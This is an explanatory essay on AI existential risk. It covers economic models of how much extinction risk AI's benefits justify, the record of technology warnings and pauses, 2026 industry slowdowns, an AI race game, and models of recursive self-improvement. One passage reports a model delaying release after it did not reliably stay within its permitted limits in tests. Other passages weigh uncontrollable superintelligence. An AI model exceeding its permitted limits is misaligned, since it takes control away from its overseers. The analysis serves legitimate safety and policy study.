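The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so the left side is now roughly 6. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, the right side is 10, so the society should start. If the risk is 2 percent, the right side is 5, so it shouldn't.

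How long it should continue depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If consumption today is set at 1, then with logarithmic utility, *u* = 6 + ln *c*, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.69. With a more sharply curved function that economists often use, *u* = 7 − 1/*c*, the first doubling raises utility from 6 to 6.5 and the second raises it to 6.75. Utility can never reach 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only about 17 percent better than it is now.

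With logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the society should use AI until 6 + ln *c* = 10, when consumption would be e⁴, or about 55 times today's level. That would take 40 years and carry a one in three chance that everyone dies. With the more curved function, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today. The society should then stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is about 4 percent.

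Under the same function, poorer people should accept more risk. Someone who consumes half as much as the average American would want to run the AI for about 11 years, with a total risk of about 11 percent. People could therefore agree about the danger of AI and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because they value extra wealth differently. Jones stresses that he made up the yearly risks for illustration.

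### What longer lives change

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk that adopting AI kills everyone. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite. The curvature of utility, *γ*, is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for the more curved function above. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

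| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because utility has a ceiling. If *γ* is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and much of economics assumes that *γ* is above 1. But economists estimate *γ* from people's choices about existing goods, and AI might create goods so different that those choices are a poor guide to their value.

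Longer lives have a much larger effect when *γ* is 2 or 3. A person can't enjoy a tenth car much, but an extra healthy year is worth about as much as the year before it. Jones puts this by saying that lower mortality and extinction risk are in the same units. In his model, doubling the lifespan raises the total of future life-years, after discounting, from 50 to about 67 for each person alive at the start. Even if AI made nobody richer, that would justify a risk of

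1 − 50 ÷ 66.7 ≈ 25 percent.

Giving more weight to the future can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones considers a case where AI makes consumption infinite and *γ* is 2. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, reducing the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI doubles lifespans, the same reduction raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 percent. The last figure is so high partly because fewer deaths with an unchanged birth rate make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example, Jones keeps the number of births per year fixed and doesn't discount the future. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population, which would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

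His model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each person faces the same danger either way, as in the example of the village. But Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than his figures suggest. His model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in his code and found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

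### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom later made waiting the main subject of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He objects to comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. Like More, he counts the deaths from disease and old age that superintelligence might prevent.

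In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, they keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live for another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or if *x* is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the extra 1,360 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

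Life expectancy is an odd measure of success here. Suppose a launch was certain to kill 96 of every 100 people and would let the other four live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, but hardly anyone would call that an improvement. Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, and he later adds considerations that the simple model omits.

The most important is that safety research could reduce the risk before launch. Let *m*₀ be the present yearly death rate of 1/40, *m*₁ the rate of 1/1,400 after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch as soon as the risk is no higher than

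(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If research reduces it by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19 percent, which takes a little over nine years to reach. If research halves the risk every year, the threshold is about 3 percent, and people should wait about four years. But if research reduces the risk by only a hundredth each year, they should launch immediately at 50 percent, because many would die of other causes while the risk hardly changed. In this model, slow progress on safety can therefore be a reason to launch sooner, although most people would take it as a reason to wait.

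Other assumptions change the dates. Discounting the future tends to favour a later launch, because it makes distant centuries of life worth less. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier launch. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the delay.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, when they can test it directly. In many of his cases, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using the system widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, researchers would run tests and launch the system sooner if it kept passing and later if it kept failing.

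Bostrom doesn't treat the plan as a policy recommendation, because a real pause could go wrong. It might come too early, or move the work into secret military programmes. Governments might set up surveillance to enforce it, and a short pause might turn into a permanent ban. He finds a pause by the leading developer more attractive, since it would end when a rival caught up, but he thinks any developer's lead is currently only a few months.

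Bostrom's paper counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a preface to the version he posted online, he says he set aside the question of how to minimise the risk of extinction, and asks readers not to fixate on the numbers. Counting future generations as well would usually favour a longer wait. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and, in present circumstances, abhorrent.

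The plan also depends on developers keeping a finished system under control while they study it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building a superintelligence would itself be fatal, and they want humanity to stop long before that point. If they are right, a pause between building the system and using it would come too late.

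## What the history of technology can and cannot show

Jones and Bostrom asked how much risk of extinction is worth taking, but nobody has measured that risk. Many people estimate it from history instead. Some argue that past warnings about technology were mostly wrong, so the warnings about AI probably are too. Others argue that nobody has ever stopped a useful technology, so trying to stop AI is pointless. Both arguments start from a count of past cases, and the count depends on which cases people include.

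### Which cases to count

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause on AI, argued in 2023 that "technology" is too mixed a category to forecast from, since it includes hair clips, computer viruses and the monitors that keep diabetics alive. She calls treating such different things as one thing a "bucket error". She also accuses enthusiasts of counting vaccines as technology but putting chemical weapons in a separate category, and then concluding that technology has an excellent record. In her view, AI could just as well be classed as a "weapon" or, one day, an "alien mind".

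The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied to Andreessen's manifesto in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He agrees that technology has probably done more than anything else to improve people's lives, but denies that this shows whether any particular technology is good. Drug makers have become much better at producing fentanyl, an opioid that kills many of its users, and almost nobody welcomes that. People benefited from learning to dry herbs and to make matches, but not from the invention of cigarettes.

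One of his readers replied that he had misread the optimists. The reader wrote that optimists don't think every invention is good, but don't trust activists and officials to pick out the bad ones. That is a better argument, but it is about who should decide, and we can't learn much about that from technology's average record.

A commenter on Elmore's essay defended a modest form of the general rule that technology is good, comparing it with the rule that lying is wrong. Most people accept that a lie is sometimes justified, but they want a strong reason first, because the rule is usually right and excuses are easy to invent. The commenter thought exceptions to the rule about technology should likewise require strong evidence, especially since many people seem to be biased against anything new.

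This is sensible advice about what to expect, but it is less useful for deciding what to do. Weak evidence can justify an exception when a mistake would do great harm, as with Kaivanto's smoke alarm. Another commenter applied this to AI, arguing that a technology with a 90 percent chance of going wonderfully and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe will probably be good, but the risk is still too high.

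Technology's good record also includes the effects of the controls people put on it. Yglesias points out that most technologies are useful only because of safeguards. Cars, for example, come with driving tests, seat belts and laws against drunk driving. The benefits of these technologies therefore can't show that people would have done as well without the rules, which a supporter of permissionless innovation needs to show.

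### False alarms and ignored warnings

The history of technology contains many exaggerated fears. Thierer (2012), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, lists campaigns against dime novels, comic books, films, rock music and video games. He calls such an episode a technopanic, an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new medium or technology, especially one that young people use. Against the claim that violent video games make children violent, he argues that researchers dispute the link, that children differ, and that a violent child may have a troubled home. He adds that even if some games did harm some children, parents could deal with it without a ban.

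*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the label "technopanic" to AI and calls 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for panics about it.

In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, Harvard professor Calestous Juma covers nearly 600 years of opposition to innovations, including coffee, the printing press, margarine, electricity and recorded music. *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, an article in The Conversation that includes an interview with Juma, attributes resistance to new technologies more to perceptions than to evidence. Some opponents also had money at stake. When mechanical refrigeration appeared in the nineteenth century, it alarmed the companies that sold natural ice, and a debate about its safety followed, according to TWAS (2016).

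Refrigeration also shows how hard it is to judge a warning. Early refrigerators used poisonous gases such as ammonia, and leaks killed people. Manufacturers later switched to nonpoisonous CFCs, which seemed to end the danger. In 1974 chemists correctly warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Refrigeration therefore appears both in Juma's history of unreasonable resistance and in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of warnings that governments acted on too late or not at all. The agency dates the first reports of injuries from radiation to 1896 and the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999.

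Juma mostly chose inventions that people now like, while the European Environment Agency chose hazards that people now regret. This selection makes each collection convincing on its own, but neither can show how often warnings come true. The agency's second volume also includes some successes, with five stories that, according to PreventionWeb, show the benefits of responding quickly to a warning.

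When people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the warning can also look like a false alarm later. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the work prevented a disaster or was mostly unnecessary.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

While preparing its first volume, the agency asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none it thought suitable. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume, describes a more thorough search, which builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

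They searched the literature and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence, meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met this definition. To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national agencies, then scientific journals.

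| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four cases were saccharin, food irradiation, a disease of maize, and swine flu. The swine flu case did the most harm. In 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme after reports of a rare nerve disease among them. By mid-December officials knew of 107 cases of the nerve disease, including six deaths. The flu never came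 back.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible at the time, since the strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a pandemic began. Others thought distributing it would then take too long, and the committee never openly discussed the idea.

The review is good evidence that most of the cases critics offered as proof of needless regulation don't prove it. But we can't use it to estimate how often warnings are right, because the 88 cases are not a random sample of warnings, and a few authors supplied most of them. The review's definition also leaves out mistakes that matter for the argument about AI. For example, the warning that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong, since large studies found no link, but it doesn't count because no government withdrew the vaccine.

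The 32 uncertain cases could also change the result. If all of them turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on them all, false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 percent of all the cases reviewed. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the reviewers also labelled many uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and doubtful statistical associations as known causes. The reviewers' "real" risks include monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that American regulators classify as generally safe.

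Hansen and Tickner looked only for false positives, so their sample can't support their conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings.

### What survivors cannot find in the record

Some people argue more simply that the world has never ended before. Elmore answers that it has ended for most of the species that ever lived. She adds that if humanity had already died out, nobody would be here to record it.

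*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this second point with a simple model. Suppose that in every million years a planet has an even chance of a certain catastrophe, which kills all its inhabitants nine times out of ten. Of 100 inhabited planets, 50 escape the catastrophe and 5 others have inhabitants who survive it, so 55 are still inhabited. The inhabitants of only 5 of those 55, about 9 percent, find traces of the catastrophe, although its true chance was 50 percent. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that people who rely on past frequencies will systematically underestimate how likely such catastrophes are.

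The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. He thinks the argument leaves out what people can learn from having survived for so long. In the example, a planet's inhabitants have a 55 percent chance of getting through each million years. Their chance of getting through 20 million years is

0.55²⁰ ≈ 0.0000064, or about 1 in 156,000.

If they are still alive after 20 million years, the danger was probably never that great. Thomas concludes that the two effects cancel out, so past frequencies are a reliable guide.

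His opponents compare survivors to someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only large fish, but she learns nothing about small ones, which would have slipped through. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has large holes. If she knows that somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that there are no small fish. He thinks a long history of survival is likewise evidence that the danger is not great, because such a history would otherwise be very unlikely.

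Thomas's reply is the stronger one for asteroids and volcanoes, which have threatened life for hundreds of millions of years. It gives little reassurance about AI, because people have not lived through any period with AI far more capable than themselves. Thomas himself notes that there is little evidence to go on when a catastrophe would come from a new technology. The fact that the world has never ended is therefore fair evidence that earlier inventions were not very likely to end it, but it doesn't show much about an invention that works differently.

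### From a track record to a probability

A poor record of warnings should make people more sceptical of the next one. If 5 percent of comparable warnings proved right, for example, the odds that a new warning is right would be 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

Now suppose there is evidence specific to this warning. For instance, some of the people who build the technology are among those who fear it. Imagine that this was so for half of the past warnings that proved right and only a tenth of those that proved wrong. The evidence is then five times likelier when a warning is right, so the odds should be five times as high:

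1/19 × 5 = 5/19, which is a probability of 5/24, or about 21 percent.

A reader who trusts the track record should still think the warning is probably wrong. But a 21 percent chance of a catastrophe would be a very good reason to take precautions, even if most past warnings were wrong.

The table shows how the answer changes with the reference class and with the strength of the evidence.

| Share of comparable warnings that proved right | Evidence 2 times likelier if right | 5 times | 20 times |
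|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 51% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% |

Someone who compares AI with comic books and rock music might start near the top of the table. Someone who compares it with industrial chemicals might start at 20 percent or higher, and someone who follows the economist Robin Hanson in grouping it with farming and industry would be asking about growth rates instead of warnings. Starting at 20 percent instead of 1 percent raises the middle column from 5 to 56 percent, a larger change than most evidence could produce. Nobody has a neutral way of choosing the class, so a person who quotes a single figure from history has usually decided the answer by choosing one.

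People also disagree about the strength of the evidence. Sceptics say that AI companies talk about danger to advertise their products' power. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that any company would market its product by how much damage it could do, and thinks many worried employees are sincere. But sincere experts can be wrong about their own inventions, as the history of genetic engineering shows. Experts may also repeat each other's arguments. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the 21 percent to about 57 percent, but a repeated argument adds almost nothing.

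### The claim that nobody can stop a technology

Even someone convinced that AI is dangerous may think restraint is hopeless. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued this in 1993 about the Singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than people transform the world, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Even if every government understood and feared the threat, he thought, each advance in automation would bring such a large economic and military advantage that banning it would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

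The economics writer Noah Smith quotes Vinge in his newsletter, Noahpinion, in November 2026 and partly agrees with him. Smith thinks that sufficiently frightened governments and companies could slow AI down but not halt it. He concludes that if AI starts to improve itself explosively at some level of ability, developers will reach that level. Halving the pace of progress would only move the explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. He also doubts that the extra years would make the explosion safe, because research on controlling AI would fall behind as soon as it began.

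His arithmetic is right, but a few years could matter a great deal. Take the figures from the example of Bostrom's model, a 50 percent risk that safety research reduces by a tenth each year. Five more years would bring it down to

0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.30.

With about 8 billion people alive, that reduction would save more than 1.6 billion lives on average. The benefit would be much smaller if, as Smith expects, the research had no influence on an explosion. But people would still choose how to build and train the system that starts it. Conitzer points out that under the popular plan of having AI take over safety research, creating that AI would be the last safety research people did themselves. If he is right, what they learn before then matters more, because they will have no later chance to use it.

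Smith's choice between slowing and halting all progress also leaves out a narrower rule. Developers could keep improving AI for medicine or programming but agree not to let it design its successors without people in charge. Such a rule would be hard to define and enforce, but companies would give up much less than under a complete halt.

Vinge's argument also assumes that whoever gets a technology first gains an advantage. That is usually true of a better engine or a cheaper chip, but it would be false of an AI that its makers couldn't control, because they would be among its victims. Governments would have no reason to want to build such an AI first, but they might still race if they doubted that it would be uncontrollable.

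### Technologies that people did hold back

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected cases in which people had strong reasons to pursue a technology but held back. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, yet nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. Other scientists condemned him, a court sent him to prison, and the practice has not spread.

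Restraint has sometimes been a mistake. In the late 1960s, several children in a small trial of a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a common bacterium, developed rheumatic fever. American regulators barred such vaccines from 1979 until 2005, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. The case still shows that people can hold back a valuable technology for decades.

Vinge could reply that human cloning offers no great military or economic advantage. Nuclear weapons are a harder case for him because they do offer a military advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them now, and South Africa built several and then dismantled them. The weapons did spread, so the record is better evidence that a technology can be slowed than that it can be stopped. Some attempts at restraint have also failed. The Soviet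 Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. The treaty had no inspections that might have caught the programme.

The closest precedent for a pause on research comes from genetic engineering. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared the experiments might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with rules requiring stricter containment for riskier experiments. The dangers proved much smaller than the biologists had feared, and the authorities relaxed the rules over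 the following years. By 1978 a company had used the technique to make human insulin.

Asilomar therefore supports both sides. The experts were too worried about their own invention, which should reduce the weight people give to warnings from AI developers. But the pause lasted only about eight months and didn't stop the technology from flourishing, so the mistake did little harm. A pause was also much easier to arrange than it would be for AI, because few laboratories could do the work, public agencies paid for most of it, and no company yet depended on it for income.

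### Pauses and pacing in 2026

AI companies have shown that they can pause training and hold back releases, at least briefly. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the end of that month. The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI paused training that let its most capable models use outside tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in tests. These were in addition to Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks.

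These pauses refute the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, but they don't show that an industry could stop for years. Each company acted alone and could resume when it chose, and OpenAI paused after security incidents that had embarrassed it.

Amodei asks for more in his call to "pace the frontier." He wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary worldwide slowdown, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg suggested the industry didn't need a common slowdown and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety.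 Zuckerberg's approach works if each company bears most of the harm from its own mistakes, but a company has too little reason to wait if the harm falls on outsiders.

Critics have also called Anthropic's position contradictory, since the company asks for a slowdown while using AI to speed up its own research. Vinge would have predicted this behaviour. A company that wants everyone to slow down may still believe that if it slowed down alone, it would only give the lead to a rival.

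An agreement would need a way to check that everyone kept to it. When METR investigated Anthropic's research this autumn, Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but it means rivals can't check one another's progress by reading public reports and would need inspectors they all trusted.

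### Chips and a growing lead

Restraint should be easier with AI than with many other technologies, because training the most powerful models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips, so a few governments could cut off the supply. The chips fill buildings that can use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors could find and count these buildings much more easily than they could find a flask in a biology lab.

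Controls on chips could support an agreement for some years, but probably not forever. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer chips, so a fixed limit on chips would allow more capable AI every year. Chips already in use would remain available, and China is trying hard to make its own.

However, AI may give its owners more reason to race. Conitzer, a computer scientist who studies game theory, imagines two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts it gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of *r* to both players. If both start it, each suffers expected damage of 2*r*.

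If *r* is ¼, both players should start, and each ends up with ½. If *r* is ¾, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gains by starting, whatever the other does, but both end up with −½, when they could have had 0 by holding back. If *r* is 1½, starting hurts a player more than it helps, so both should hold back even if they don't trust each other.

The result changes if a second attempt adds no risk, for instance because self-improving AI either always destroys humanity or never does. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too. With *r* at 1½, both would be better off without candles, and neither would light any if sure the other wouldn't. Conitzer thinks AI companies may be drifting into the bad outcome out of habit, as if the neighbours had always burned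 tiny candles safely and the shops now sold only huge ones.

Conitzer doesn't model a lead that grows, but his game is easy to extend to include one. In the version where the damage adds up and *r* is 1½, both players should hold back. We can add the assumption that a company that falls behind can never catch up, which lowers its payoff by a further 1. If its rival starts, the company now gets −2½ by holding back and −2 by starting, so it should start too. If its rival holds back, it should still hold back. The players are now in much the same position as the neighbours with the candles.

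Now suppose that a company that starts alone gains an extra 1 from its growing lead. It then gets ½, rather than the 0 it would get by waiting. Starting is now the best choice whatever the rival does, even though both companies get −2 if they both start. A compounding lead can therefore make companies race to develop a technology that nobody should want.

The remedy depends on which of these games the companies are in. In the version with the candles, each company will wait if it can see that the other is waiting, so inspectors who count chips might be enough. If each gains by starting alone, inspection alone won't stop them. Somebody must also be able to punish the company that starts, for example by cutting off its supply of chips, and the company must lose more from the punishment than the ½ it would gain.

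## How AI could speed up its own development

A company's lead in AI could grow over time if its models did more and more of its research. In most industries a lead tends to shrink, because rivals copy the leader and the leader's engineers run out of easy improvements.

The same possibility could undermine many general arguments about technology, because most of them depend on people doing the research. The number of trained researchers grows slowly, so inventions have mostly arrived at a pace that schools, courts and regulators could keep up with. If AI did the research, inventions could arrive much faster. Any argument that depends on people having enough time to adapt could then fail, even if AI resembled electricity in every other way.

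### Engines that pumped out their own mines

Earlier technologies also contributed to their own improvement. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of a coal mine in the English Midlands. Engines like his let miners dig deeper, and the extra coal ran more engines. Steam later powered the ironworks that made engine parts and the railways that carried coal and iron. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies are arguably part of some loop like this.

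The loop increased the number of engines much faster than the number of inventors. More engines gave engineers more experience, but people still had to devise every improvement. Newcomen's design wasted most of its heat, and 57 years passed before James Watt patented a much better one.

Computers went further by taking over some of the design work. In 1971 Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors, and people drew its layout by hand. Some chips now have more than 100 billion, and no team could arrange them without software that runs on earlier chips. Engineers still had to decide what to build, develop new materials and find out why test chips failed. These jobs limited how fast chips improved, and the industry hired more people to do them.

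### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1966) considered what would happen if machines took over those jobs too. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design one better still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

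This argument shows that progress could continue without people, but not that it would get faster. Suppose each machine thinks twice as fast as the one before, but its successor takes three times as much thought to design. Each design then takes 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 times as long as the last, and progress slows. If each successor took 1.5 times as much thought instead, each design would take three-quarters as long as the last, and progress would accelerate. Good's conclusion therefore depends on whether the machines get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

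### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists have measured how fast research gets harder in other fields. Growth theories in 1995 implied that more researchers should mean faster growth. That year, Charles Jones pointed out that the United States had far more researchers than in earlier decades, yet its economy was growing no faster.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked for the same pattern in particular industries. They divided the growth rate of some result, such as crop yields, by the number of researchers working on it. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per unit of effort had fallen 41-fold, halving about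 every 13 years. They found similar declines in most of their measures of farming and medicine, and in more than 85 percent of the companies they studied.

Whether AI research speeds up depends on how much effort each doubling takes, which Bloom and colleagues measured. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as the original, and the next doubling adds another 32 million times the original density, so it naturally takes more people than the first doubling did. That is a fair complaint about the word, but it doesn't change the amount of effort they measured.

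Their figures can also be used to calculate the returns to research, *r*. For AI, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent, so the equivalent figure for chips is 35 ÷ 7 = 5. For the whole economy, productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year and research effort by about 4.3 percent, so the figure is about 0.35. For corn yields, it is about 0.14 to 0.22.

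Chips therefore had very high returns to research, but the industry still grew at a steady pace because making chips denser didn't produce more chip researchers. Companies had to hire them, and could increase their research effort by only about 7 percent a year.

### The threshold

A simple model shows what changes when AI does the research. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *R* the total research effort so far. In suitable units,

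*A* = *R*^*r*.

Suppose AI does all the research and the company has a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research proceeds twice as fast. The rate at which *R* grows is therefore proportional to *A*, and we can choose units so that

d*R*/d*t* = *A* = *R*^*r*.

For *A* to double, *R* must become 2^(1/*r*) times as large. The next doubling then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, but twice as much efficiency means that the work goes twice as fast. So each doubling takes

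2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before.

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential. If *r* is 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is 2, each takes about 0.71 times as long. When the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about 8.5, then 6, then 4.2, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is

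12 ÷ (1 − 0.71) ≈ 41 months,

using the unrounded ratio. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must break down before then.

The table shows how many months the software takes to reach various levels of efficiency if the first doubling always takes 12 months.

| *r* | 8 times as efficient | 32 times | 1,024 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50 | 119 | 642 | None |
| 1 | 36 | 60 | 120 | None |
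| 1.2 | 32 | 48 | 75 | 110 |
| 2 | 26 | 34 | 40 | 41 |

An *r* of 1.2 leads to an explosion, but growth in the first three years differs little from exponential growth, so people might cross the threshold without noticing for some time. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses 1.2 as its middle estimate of *r*, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Davidson and Houlden also allow for researchers duplicating one another's work. Two AI researchers may have the same idea, so doubling their number may less than double the useful work they do. If this halves the exponent in the formula, each doubling at an *r* of 2 takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the limit rises from 41 months to about 75. The threshold stays at 1 because their *r* already includes the effect.

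Even with an *r* below 1, progress could be fast for a while, because replacing people with AI could cause a sudden jump in speed at the start. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate is that software progress would become eight times as fast. If efficiency had been doubling every 12 months, the first doubling after the jump would take 1.5 months. With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling would take longer than the last, and progress would return to its old speed after seven doublings. Those seven doublings would make software 128 times as efficient in about 30 months, compared with seven years at the old speed.

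### Chips, training time and ceilings

The model assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A company with a hundred times as many AI researchers and the same number of chips can't run a hundred times as many experiments of the same size. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that more efficient software could get around this limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs.

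That works only if small experiments reveal what will help a large model. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. To show why this matters, they give an extreme case in which a model's capability is

the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*,

where *T* is the computing power used to train it. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* any further does nothing until the company gets more chips. They add that researchers may have looked for improvements of this kind because they expected to have more chips every year, and that they might find others if chips ran short.

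Training a new model can also take months, and an improvement can't speed up research through the next model until that model is ready. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that this delay limits how quickly progress can speed up. If each improvement leads to 1.5 times as much improvement in the next generation, and a generation takes six months, the extra progress can grow by at most half every six months, however many researchers the company has. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to finish training sooner. Davidson and Houlden try a version of their model in which companies do this, and still find that progress could easily be more than three times as fast as in recent years.

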